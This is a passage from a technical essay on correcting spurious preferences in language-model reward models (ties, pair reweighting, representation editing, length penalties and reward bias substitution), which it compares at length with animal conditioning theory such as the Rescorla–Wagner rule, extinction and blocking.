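The reason ties leave quality alone is visible in the equations for the final weights. Let a share $\alpha$ of the training data be ordinary pairs and the rest ties, and let $T$ be the average squared cue difference within a tie. In the straight-line approximation, with $\beta$ set to 1, the weights satisfy

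$$\alpha\,(\Sigma_{cc}\theta_c + \Sigma_{cs}\theta_s) = 2\alpha\,\mu_c$$

$$\alpha\,(\Sigma_{cs}\theta_c + \Sigma_{ss}\theta_s) + (1-\alpha)\,T\,\theta_s = 2\alpha\,\mu_s$$

The first equation is for quality. Ties have no quality difference, so they add nothing to it, and $\alpha$ cancels. The second equation is for the cue, and there the ties add a term that pulls the cue's weight toward zero. Random labels add nothing to the right-hand side because they mark the response with the cue as better half the time.

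In an earlier example with a cue advantage of 0.3, the weights were 0.24 for the cue and 0.90 for quality. If half the data are ties with $T = 1$, the cue weight falls to 0.11 and the quality weight rises to 0.96. The quality weight rises because the model now uses quality for some of the predictions it had based on the cue. A general penalty on large weights would have shrunk both.

Ties make the reward model slightly worse at predicting ordinary preferences when the cue is informative. For example, if the model measures quality badly and length helps to compensate, ties still suppress the model's use of length.

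Moya and colleagues used the invented hotels, whose lobby size and similar details had tracked their value in training, to compare ordinary DPO with DPO that included ties. For the ties, they chose hotels that were nearly equal in value but differed as much as possible in the irrelevant details.

| Irrelevant details in the test | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| correlated with value, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
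| uncorrelated with value | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| correlated in reverse | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The gain under reversal is large, and accuracy on familiar pairs did not fall. The model may still rely somewhat on the details, since a model that ignored them should do about equally well in all three tests. But the tests may also differ in difficulty, because the lowest accuracy with ties is in the middle row, where a leftover preference should have done less damage than under reversal.

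### Choosing ties by surprise

Making ties is laborious, and some teach much more than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, derived how much a single tie changes a model that has already been trained. Averaged over the two possible labels, and again with $\beta$ at 1, the tie pushes the cue weights against the current preference by

$$\big(\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\big)\,d$$

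where $m$ is the score difference that the model gives the two responses and $d$ is their difference in spurious features. The bracket is a prediction error. The model should give each response a 50% chance, and a tie teaches it something only to the extent that it doesn't. How far the weights then move also depends on how strongly the ordinary pairs resist the push.

Calculating that resistance takes a lot of computation. Under simplifying assumptions about how ties vary, the best rule that takes little computation is to pick the ties with the largest score difference in either direction, which requires only scoring the responses. In a linear simulation, 100 ties picked this way helped as much as about 300 random ones. The researchers then used DPO to train small Llama models on hotels and on a task in which the safer of two responses always won and usually contained more copies of an emoji.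 They tested the models with the correlations reversed. On hotels, accuracy was 92.1% after training with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. On the emoji task, it was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

A program made these ties by swapping the irrelevant details or deleting the emojis, so the responses were equal in everything that mattered. In ordinary preference data, a large score difference between two supposedly equal responses may mean that one is better and the reward model scored it correctly. The selection rule would favour these false ties, and training on them would teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality.

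### Reweighting the existing pairs

Wang and colleagues, who trained the Gemma reward model that preferred well-formatted wrong answers in mathematics, changed the contingency without writing any new responses. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained network and recorded each version's loss on every training pair and on three parts of RM-Bench. If the versions that fit a certain pair better also do better when style favours the wrong response, then giving that pair more weight should improve such comparisons. The *susceptibility* of a benchmark loss $\phi$ to a pair $z$ expresses this as a covariance over the sampled networks,

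$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_z - L\big]$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ the average training loss. They then solved for the pair weights that should raise the loss where style favours the better response and lower it where style favours the worse one, and trained a new reward model with those weights. About 5% of the pairs came out with negative weights, and for these they swapped the labels.

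| RM-Bench | Better response has more style | Equal style | Worse response has more style |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole benchmark, before | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| whole benchmark, after | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| chat, before | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| chat, after | 65.5% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| mathematics, before | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| mathematics, after | 77.3% | 58.4% | 35.2% |

In chat, the average preference for style disappeared. Style still affected the scores, since accuracy was about nine points lower when the two responses differed in style, whichever one had more of it. About half of the preference remained in mathematics, and the results barely changed in code. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points. The target and the measure of success both came from RM-Bench, so these gains are probably larger than they would be on an unrelated test.

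The worst side effect was a drop in accuracy, from 96.3% to 52.2%, on harmless requests, which a model should answer, when the helpful answer had more style than the refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal. A model trained on such pairs learns to prefer answers to refusals, but also long responses to short ones, and the reweighting had suppressed both preferences. Setting separate targets for each type of prompt improved accuracy on the hardest comparisons by 10.2 points instead of 14.2. It also raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3.

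Reweighting is not extinction, because the new model starts from the base language model and never fully acquires the old preference. The same is true when ties are in the training data from the start. Only Bharadwaj and colleagues' procedure, like extinction, trains a reward model that already has the preference, and they did not test whether the preference came back.

### Editing the network

Developers can also leave the training data alone and edit the finished model. Fein and colleagues had identified a direction $p$ in the final internal representation $h$ that separates verbose from concise solutions. To correct the score, they replace the representation with

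$$h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

which sets the position along $p$ to zero and keeps everything at right angles to it. Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. For the old DeBERTa model, the rank correlation between score and length on that benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07, although the direction came from arithmetic solutions. Among 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation across the five models fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on general prompts and from 0.08 to 0.01 on arithmetic. For the general prompts, however, the researchers built a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the arithmetic one.

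| Cue | Effect of removing a linear direction |
|---|---|
| length | large reduction, for models that reward length and models that penalise it |
| hedging | smaller penalty in all five models |
| answer order | smaller effect of position in three of the five models |
| agreement with the user | less agreement with wrong suggestions, but also with right ones, or other trade-offs |
| one language model's style | resists correction by a single direction |

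Even a cue that can be removed may share its direction with useful information. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how the reward models' preference for high confidence correlated with their ability to identify the right answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork model built on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one built on Llama, where the preference for confidence had been partly justified. Removing half of each direction left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35.

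Sun and colleagues, who had reduced the preference for formatting by switching off individual features, also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain text from every response's representation. A Skywork model's accuracy then rose from 47.3% to 81.5% where the worse response had more formatting but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% where the better one did, so the model had begun to penalise formatting. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to format and content being entangled. Another likely reason is that the edit also shifts plain responses by the full amount, which may give them representations that ordinary text never has. Fein and colleagues' projection removes only as much of the cue as a response contains, and it preserved accuracy.

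BiasReducer, the method of Liu and colleagues, edits only the final layer's weights $w$. For each of several cues, it finds the direction $C$ in which the internal representation varies with the cue and changes the weights to

$$w - \lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the score no longer depends on position along $C$. The method sets $\lambda$ using ordinary preference data, so that accuracy on that data falls by no more than a fixed amount. For each new dataset, it then selects the cues that most affect the scores, without using preference labels. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the RM-Bench pairs where the worse response has more style, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on the Chatbot Arena pairs where style favours the rejected response.

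Those two tests contain only pairs in which style favours the worse answer, so a model that had learned to penalise style would also improve on them. Liu and colleagues ran a more informative test by training two small language models against one reward model, both before and after editing it. With the edited version, the Qwen policy's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated their quality at 4.53 out of 10 instead of 4.29. The Llama policy's answers were also shorter, with the same quality rating. The judge rated both policies as less sycophantic with the edited version.

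All these edits suppress a preference but leave its basis in the network, so removing the edit restores the old scores exactly. In that limited sense, the edits resemble extinction as Bouton describes it more than the training remedies do. But the network has learned nothing from the edit, and the return of the old scores would not count as recovery.

### When one cue replaces another

A correction can succeed on its target and still fail. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length from the score:

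$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They trained four policies at each of three penalties using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The table compares the policies trained without a penalty to those trained with the largest penalty, $\lambda = 8$.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
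| average confidence the policy states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The policy's answers became shorter, more confident and less often correct. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change, and its tendency to give in to the user showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change in both.

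Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and attribute it to optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. The experiment doesn't fully establish that explanation, because hedging takes words, and a length penalty therefore discourages it even if confidence has no effect on the reward model's score. Fein and colleagues had also found that the same Llama-based reward model penalises verbose solutions in arithmetic, so the length penalty may have overcorrected a score that was nearly neutral on length instead of removing a strong preference for it. Repeating the training with the confidence direction removed from the reward model would show how much that model contributed to the shift in confidence.

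The update rule shows how substitution can also happen inside a reward model. Suppose that lists and bold text always appear together and that people choose the response with both 82% of the time. The two weights must add up to 1.5, and if they started equal, each is 0.75. If we then add ties that differ only in lists, the weight of lists falls to zero and the weight of bold text rises to 1.5, which fits both the ties and the original pairs perfectly. The list preference is gone, but the total bonus for formatted answers is unchanged. Adding ties that vary bold text too would fix this, much as Moya and colleagues varied several irrelevant details of their hotels at once.

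Louis Matzel, Todd Schachtman and Ralph Miller reported a similar effect in rats in 1985. When they extinguished the stronger of two signals that the rats had learned together, the rats responded more to the weaker one.

### Why a fixed dataset can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results of a correction by what happens to the policy trained afterwards.

| Quality of the policy's responses | Other spurious cues unchanged | Another spurious cue changes |
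|---|---|---|
| improves | success | success with a side effect |
| stays the same | no effect | substitution |
| falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection apart. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response in the set. The reason is that the best policy depends on the policy that training starts from:

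$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two starting policies each hedge in half their answers. In the first, hedging makes an answer longer, and the extra penalty divided by $\beta$ is 0.7. The penalty then multiplies the odds of hedging by $e^{-0.7}$, or about one half, so hedging falls from 50% to 33% of answers. In the second, hedged and direct answers are equally long, so hedging stays at 50%. The reward model and its benchmark results are the same in both cases, so the difference can be found only by examining the policies' own responses.

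Benchmarks that record only which response scores higher also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Many corrections change this scale, which affects the policy. Doubling every score, for example, has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$, even though it changes no ranking.

Measuring the policy's responses before and after the correction is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This second theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes in the table are defined by those measurements. It is useful because it identifies what researchers need to report, which is the true quality of the responses and the amount of every spurious cue they care about. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two starting policies from different model families. A clean result would not rule out problems with cues that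 weren't measured.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies, and none reported this evidence. Five showed a fall in quality in at least one setting, two of them in Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests. Twelve reported better policies but did not track the other cues, and thirteen did not measure the policy's quality. No study had measured the policy's confidence, which a length penalty is likely to change. Liu and colleagues' policy tests come closer because they track quality, verbosity and sycophancy, but they also leave out confidence.

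In one re-test, a correction for length bias worked on pooled data but left or created biases within narrower sets of answers. The published method fits a curve to the relation between length and score, then subtracts it. Across all general prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04 for five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had previously favoured either longer or shorter ones. On arithmetic, all five ended up favouring longer answers, and the correlation was stronger than at the start for the four newer models. When the corrected scores were used to pick the best of many answers, one model's accuracy on arithmetic fell by 3.6 points.

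### Has a removed cue ever returned?

These arithmetic results look only a little like renewal. A correction that works in one setting fails in another, but the curve fit comparisons within a prompt poorly from the start, so the failure can be explained without an earlier preference coming back. Reward models that penalise padding in arithmetic and reward style in conversation are also suggestive, but nobody measured the same models before and after curation. None of these studies shows a removed preference returning in a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues showed substitution, in a policy rather than a reward model.

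A test of whether a removed cue comes back could follow Bouton and Bolles. Researchers would train a reward model on conversational prompts, with an arbitrary marker planted in the chosen responses, and confirm that the model also favours the marker in mathematics. They would then train it on tied pairs of mathematics responses that differ only in the marker, until the marker no longer affects the score there, and measure the marker's effect in conversation again. They would train a comparison model on the same mathematics pairs without the marker, to measure how much the preference fades with any further training. If the marker's effect in conversation stays close to the comparison model's, the ties have suppressed the preference only where they were applied, as in renewal.

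Next, researchers would remove the marker's effect in both settings, then train the model and a second model that had never seen the marker on the same few new pairs, in which the response with the marker is preferred. Under the linear rule, both would learn at the same speed, because a weight that has returned to zero is the same as one that was never trained. If the first model learned faster, the network would have kept something from its earlier training, perhaps an internal feature that detects the marker.

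Researchers would distinguish return from substitution by measuring the marker and a panel of other cues at every stage, both in the reward model's scores and in a policy trained against them. The marker's own effect would rise again if it had returned, whereas in substitution it would stay at zero while another cue's effect, or that cue's frequency in the policy's responses, increased.

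## Where does the comparison with animal learning fail?

The comparison likens a cue such as a list to Pavlov's metronome, the "chosen" label to food, and the score to saliva, but none of these matches is exact. Some of the differences matter only if conditioning means that a signal comes to trigger a reflex, a view most psychologists have abandoned. Others mean that well-known effects in animals have no counterpart in reward models, or that animals and reward models should behave differently in the same experiment.

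### Labels, rewards and reflexes

Food benefits a hungry dog, but a reward model does not benefit from predicting the chosen label. The label only determines which way training moves the weights. The name "reward model" obscures this, because the score is a reward for the policy, not for the reward model itself.

The best reply is that the Rescorla–Wagner rule doesn't include how good food is for the animal either. It represents the outcome only by a target and a learning rate. Animals also learn to associate signals that don't yet matter to them. In *sensory preconditioning*, an experimenter pairs two neutral signals, such as a light and a tone, and later pairs the tone with shock. The animal then fears the light too, so it must have learned that the light went with the tone before either one mattered.

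De Houwer, Hughes and Barnes-Holmes (2018) define associative learning as an effect, the impact of paired events on behaviour, whatever process produces it. A reward model needs no appetite to meet this definition. It only has to score lists differently because they were paired with the chosen label. But the definition also covers every classifier that learns from labelled examples, so it gives no reason to expect blocking or any other particular result from animal research.

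Unlike reward models, animals learn something about the outcome itself. If a rat learns that a tone signals food and the same food later makes it ill, the rat responds less to the tone, even though the tone and the illness never occurred together. The label never appears in a reward model's input, so researchers have nothing comparable to the food that they could devalue. They can change the model's response to a cue such as lists only by changing the weights.

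A reward model also has no reflex before training. Pavlov's dogs already salivated at food, whereas a reward model's output layer usually starts with arbitrary weights. This difference matters less under Rescorla's 1988 account, which describes conditioning as learning the relations among events rather than as one stimulus coming to evoke the original response to another. The learned response need not resemble the original one. A rat jumps when it gets a shock, but usually freezes at a tone that signals shock. A score that rises when a text contains a list fits this account better than the older one, though the reward model learns only the relation between features of a text and people's choices.

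### No order, no delay, no wear

Animal conditioning depends on the order of events. When Pavlov's colleague Krestovnikov presented the outcome before the cue, the dog learned nothing from 427 pairings. The cue and the label in a preference pair have no order, because both responses and the label enter a single calculation. Conditioning theory's predictions about order and delay therefore have no counterpart in reward models, and the comparison fails on this point. The part of the theory about which signals predict the outcome still applies.

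Measurement also affects the two learners differently. Testing an animal without the outcome is itself extinction, so every test weakens the response it measures. Scoring responses doesn't change a finished reward model's weights, so extinction requires retraining it on new labels. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes a cycle in which the updated policy and additional human feedback are used to refine the reward model. If the policy has started to overuse lists, responses with lists may lose comparisons in the new feedback, and retraining will then reduce the weight the reward model gives to lists.

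Fixed weights are an advantage for an experimenter. The same network can score thousands of counterfactual pairs, and copies with identical weights can be trained differently. Neither is possible with animals, which has made the theory hard to test on individuals. Calcagni, Harris and Pellón (2020), in *Beyond Rescorla-Wagner*, analysed long records from individual animals and found that responding often rose past its final level, fell back and rose again over many trials. The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not predict these swings, and averaging over animals hides them.

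Calcagni and colleagues compare learning to a ball rolling into a bowl. The ball normally overshoots the bottom and rolls back. The Rescorla–Wagner curve is the special case in which friction exactly prevents this. They note that training methods for neural networks often include a similar term, called momentum. Reward models are commonly trained with such methods, so a cue's weight could overshoot there too. Researchers could check by measuring the cue's effect after every batch of a single training run.

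### Signals with a history

Lists and bold text, unlike Pavlov's metronome, already have a meaning from pretraining. Animals' experience before an experiment also affects what they learn, in ways that the Rescorla–Wagner rule does not explain.

One example is *latent inhibition*, which is slow learning about familiar signals. If an experimenter plays a tone many times by itself and then starts pairing it with food, the animal takes longer to respond than it would with a new tone. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, playing the tone alone should change nothing. The tone has no strength and no outcome follows, so the error is zero. Pearce and Hall (1980) took up cases like this, in which pairing fails to produce learning, and judged that no existing explanation covered all of them. Their alternative makes a signal's salience on trial $n$ depend on how surprising the outcome was on the previous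 trial with that signal:

$$\alpha_n = \Big|\lambda_{n-1} - \sum V_{n-1}\Big|$$

After many tones followed by nothing, the outcome no longer surprises the animal, and $\alpha$ is close to zero. The animal then learns almost nothing from the first pairing of the tone with food, though that pairing restores the tone's salience for the next one.

Animals learn more slowly about a cue they have already met without consequence, an effect called latent inhibition. A linear reward model should not show it, because a cue that appears in both responses of every pair cancels out of the update. A deep network may even learn faster about familiar cues. Pretraining on text full of lists gives it internal features that detect lists, and attaching weight to an existing feature is probably faster than building one for an unfamiliar code. One could test this by training one copy of a reward model on pairs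 with an arbitrary marker in both responses and another copy on the same pairs without it, then training both on pairs with the marker only in the chosen response. The first copy would learn more slowly than the second if there were latent inhibition, and faster if familiarity helped.

The psychologist John Garcia found that which cue an animal learns to avoid also depends on the outcome. In 1966 he and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that produced a flash and a click at each lick. They then made some of the rats ill and gave others shocks. The ill rats later avoided the flavour but not the flash and click, and the shocked rats did the opposite. In related work, rats learned to avoid a taste even when the illness began more than an hour after they tasted it.

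The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce this reversal. It multiplies a salience for the signal, $\alpha_x$, by a learning rate for the outcome, $\eta$. If $\alpha_{\text{taste}}$ is greater than $\alpha_{\text{flash}}$, then taste must gain more associative strength than the flash, whatever the outcome is.

Neural networks learn some cues more readily than others. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained image classifiers on data in which several cues identified the class equally well, then tested them on images in which the cues disagreed. The ranking of cues by how much the networks relied on them was largely the same across architectures and starting weights. Differences in salience are enough to explain a fixed ranking like this. Garcia's rats, however, ranked cues differently depending on the outcome, and an ordinary reward model can't show this because it has only one outcome,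 the chosen label.

The agent showed half of Garcia's pattern when it learned to search the web on seeing a line that imitated a web index, while a notebook header with the same contingency barely increased its searching. To show the other half, it would have to learn to run code in response to the header more easily than in response to the web-index line. Researchers could test the full pattern in a reward model with separate outputs for helpfulness and safety. They could plant an apology and a list together, pair both with one output or the other, and check whether the cue that gains more weight changes with the output.

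### Rescorla–Wagner inside attention

The Rescorla–Wagner rule adds up the strengths of the signals present. A deep network represents different cues and prompts with overlapping internal features, so a list's effect on the score can depend on the question and on what else the response contains. Signals also interact in animal learning. In a theory John Pearce proposed in 1987, an animal learns about the whole combination of signals and transfers only part of that learning to each signal alone. Such interactions are therefore compatible with conditioning, but they make the Rescorla–Wagner rule's predictions less reliable.

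In *Attention as Conditioning*, Mu Qiao found a place in language models where the rule holds exactly. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier parts of a text while processing later ones. In *linear attention*, the network turns each token into a key $k$ and a value $v$ and stores the association between them in a matrix $S$. The basic version adds every new association to the matrix:

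$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t$$

A variant called DeltaNet first works out which value the matrix already predicts for the key and then stores only the error:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t^{\top}\big(v_t - k_t S_{t-1}\big)$$

If the key is the signal, the value is the outcome and $S$ holds the associative strengths, then the first equation is learning by contiguity and the second is the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

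Most language models use *softmax attention* instead. It keeps all the earlier keys and values and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the current query. This does not correspond exactly to any of the classical theories. Qiao compared the rules in simulations and in small networks trained to recall arbitrary associations but never trained on conditioning experiments. The two blocking columns use different scales, so only figures within a column are comparable.

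| Attention rule | Equivalent theory | Blocking, simulated | Blocking, trained networks | Response lost in extinction, trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic linear | contiguity | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0% |
| DeltaNet | Rescorla–Wagner | 0.94 | 0.10 | 96% |
| softmax | none | 0.00 | 0.01 | 99% |

Blocking separates DeltaNet from the other two, as the theory predicts, but extinction does not, because the softmax networks lost the response just as completely by some other means. A reward model that stops favouring a cue after contrary examples therefore gives little evidence about how it learns.

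Overshadowing is also easy to misread, because a difference in response between two cues trained together can reflect their salience alone. When one cue was three times as strong as the other, DeltaNet responded 3.12 times as much to the stronger cue. The contiguity rule, which has no competition between cues, gave a ratio of 3.04. A test of competition therefore also needs models trained on one cue alone.

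The simulated blocking of 0.94 depends on the assumption that the network represents a pair of cues as the sum of its representations of each cue. When Qiao rescaled the pair's representation to the same overall size as a single cue's, blocking fell to 0.67. Transformers rescale their internal representations at every layer, so blocking in a real reward model may well be weaker than the linear rule predicts.

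Qiao applies the identity only to associations that form while a network reads a text, and calls only this fast process Pavlovian. He excludes the slow training of the weights by gradient descent. A reward model learns its preference for lists through that slow training, so the identity doesn't cover it. The argument for gradient training rests instead on a resemblance between the Bradley–Terry update and the same error-correction rule. This resemblance is close only while the network's features stay fixed. Both the identity and the resemblance would apply to a reward model built with DeltaNet attention that read several labelled comparisons in its prompt before scoring a new response.

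### The policy as a second learner

Unlike the reward model, which only predicts labels, the policy is an instrumental learner, because its own output determines its score. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same line between algorithms for prediction, which they relate to classical conditioning, and algorithms for control, which they relate to instrumental conditioning. In its simplest form, the policy's update after producing response $y$ is

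$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

*Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that this is the gradient for imitating the response, multiplied by its reward. Most algorithms first subtract an average reward, so a response with a below-average reward becomes less likely.

A rat has to press the lever before food can reinforce pressing. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much this matters for language models by rewarding them only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time at first, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Clay and colleagues found that a reward for partial progress, such as getting closer to the target text, can teach a model something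 it almost never did before. Animal trainers call this *shaping*. They reward a rat first for approaching the lever, then for touching it, and finally only for pressing it.

A reward model's score can shape behaviour in the same way, because it has many levels and may rise a little with each additional heading or bold phrase. This may help explain how PPO made bold text common in a policy that at first rarely used it. The policy initially used bold even less often than the smaller Qwen model produced its quotation, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

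Instrumental learners can also pick up habits that the reward doesn't favour. The psychologist B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 that hungry pigeons, fed at regular intervals whatever they did, began to repeat movements such as turning in circles. He thought the food had reinforced whatever each bird happened to be doing, though later researchers disputed this. Clay and colleagues describe a similar effect in models trained with random rewards. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, random rewards can strengthen the answers a model already gives most often, which helps if those answers are correct. On a broad range of prompts, random rewards made the model's output more random and its abilities worse. So a policy may drift toward lists simply because it already produced many of them.

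A reward model's score may work like a *conditioned reinforcer*, a signal that reinforces behaviour because of what it predicts. A rat will press a lever for a click if the click used to come with food. Sutton and Barto give money as an example for people. Like the click and money, the score has no value in itself, and developers use it because it predicts human preferences.

A rat that works for a click has learned that the click predicts food, but the policy has never learned that high scores predict human approval. Its training algorithm treats the score as reward from the start, so for the policy the score is more like food than like a click. The reward model has learned to predict approval but doesn't act on its predictions. The score is therefore a conditioned reinforcer only if one regards the two networks as parts of a single learner. Lambert and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement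 learning* (2026) instead compare the reward model to an environment, which fits this division better.

The distinction matters when the reward model's scores stop matching human preferences. A rat gradually stops responding to a click that no longer brings food, but a fixed reward model keeps giving lists high scores even after users tire of them, because it isn't updated on their reactions. The policy has no other information about what people want, so it won't stop producing lists on its own.

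### Links or beliefs?

Another objection concerns the animal theory itself, in which the Rescorla–Wagner rule describes how links between events grow stronger or weaker. In *Link-based learning theory creates more problems than it solves*, Mitchell, De Houwer and Lovibond defend the view that people have no separate system for forming such links. On their account, a person in a conditioning experiment forms a *proposition*, a belief such as "the tone causes the shock", and reasons from it. Blocking then occurs because the person concludes that the light already explains the shock, so there is no reason to think the tone causes it. The account readily explains why people come to fear a light when merely told that a shock will follow it.

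If people learn by forming propositions rather than associative links, the similarity between the Rescorla–Wagner rule and reward-model training reveals little about human learning. Critics of this view argue that associative links are real. McLaren, Forrest and colleagues (2014), in *Associations and Propositions*, point to the sea slug *Aplysia*, which shows blocking and responds to contingency. Neuroscientists have traced the slug's learning to changes in the connections between its sensory and motor neurons. The rabbit's conditioned blink, which depends on an error-correcting circuit, can also be explained without propositions.

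McLaren and colleagues tested people with a task that gave them little opportunity to reason. Participants pressed a left or right key as quickly as possible when one of two circles filled in. Unknown to them, the sequence of the last two trials and the colour of a square that flashed just before the circle filled both helped to predict the side. The researchers report that the cues competed even under these conditions, which is hard to explain if competition requires conscious inference. Perruchet (2015), in *Dissociating Conscious Expectancies From Automatic Link Formation in Associative Learning*, reviews cases in which people's responses don't match their conscious expectations. In one, a puff of air to the eye follows a tone at random half the time. After several puffs in a row, people expect the next one less but blink more.

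Several researchers take a middle position. McLaren (2009), in *Both rules and associations are required to predict human behaviour*, argues that one kind of learning is not enough. *A one-system theory that is not propositional* (2009) argues that associative links and propositions describe the same learning at different levels, because reasoning needs an underlying mechanism and links could be that mechanism. The later *Mackintosh lecture* also presents thought as built on association.

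That last position fits reward models best. Training changes them only by adjusting connections, but they start out as language models and can respond to the meaning of an instruction. In fear experiments, people who are told that the shocks are over often lose much of their fear at once, without any extinction trials. One could add "formatting does not matter here" to a reward model's prompt and see whether a list still raises the score as much. If the list's effect shrank immediately, a fixed link between lists and the chosen label would not fully explain it.

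### What the vocabulary adds

Machine learning has its own names for these problems, including one borrowed from animal psychology, "Clever Hans". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but had learned to read the questioner's facial expressions, and he failed when he couldn't see the face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour but were smelling the paint. The paper calls such solutions *shortcuts*, meaning rules that work on data like the training data but fail under other conditions.

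| Term | What it describes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| spurious correlation | a pattern in the data | the cue predicts the label but doesn't improve the response |
| shortcut | a rule that a trained model uses | the model does well on familiar data and badly where the cue misleads |
| conditioned stimulus | where a response came from | changing the contingency in training changes the response |

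The terms overlap without being interchangeable. A preference for lists can be conditioned without being a shortcut, if people really do like lists.

Conditioning research's most useful contribution is its control groups. Rescorla explained in 1967 that experimenters needed them because animals also change for reasons other than the contingency. For example, a few shocks can make a rat jump at any sudden noise, even one that was never paired with a shock. The proposed experiment includes a second, untrained marker to avoid mistaking a similar general change in a reward model for conditioning. *Attention as Conditioning* shows how much such controls can matter. A small DeltaNet appeared to recover 8.1% of an extinguished response, but the figure fell to 0.3% once Qiao compared the cue with one the network had never seen and kept the test within the text positions used in training.

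Conditioning theory also predicts that learning about a cue depends on what else predicts the label. This prediction is a limited advantage, since researchers studying image classifiers discovered such an effect, gradient starvation, without the theory. Geirhos and colleagues mention blocking, but only in a footnote. Animal researchers have varied the order of training more, and their literature contains effects that few people working on reward models would think to look for.

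The comparison with animal learning can fail on *peak shift*. In 1959 Harley Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres but not at one with a slightly longer wavelength. Afterwards they pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour further from the unrewarded light than the one that had brought food. A linear reward model trained on pairs in which the chosen response has four bullet points and the rejected one has two would show no such peak, because its score would rise with every additional bullet. People can show peak shift too, but McLaren and colleagues found that they tend to follow a rule instead if they have the time and opportunity to notice how the stimuli are related. Scoring copies of one answer with its content split into two, four, eight or sixteen bullets would show whether a deep reward model's score peaks, as the pigeons' pecking did, or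 keeps rising.

Despite these benefits, the terms can mislead. "Reflex" suggests a fixed response, yet a cue's effect on the score can change with the prompt. "Reward" suggests that the network wants something. Geirhos and colleagues warn against attributing human abilities to a network when a shortcut would explain its behaviour, and it is just as easy to attribute an animal's appetites to it. The most harmful suggestion may be that a conditioned preference will fade without reinforcement, because a reward model's preference lasts until someone changes the weights.
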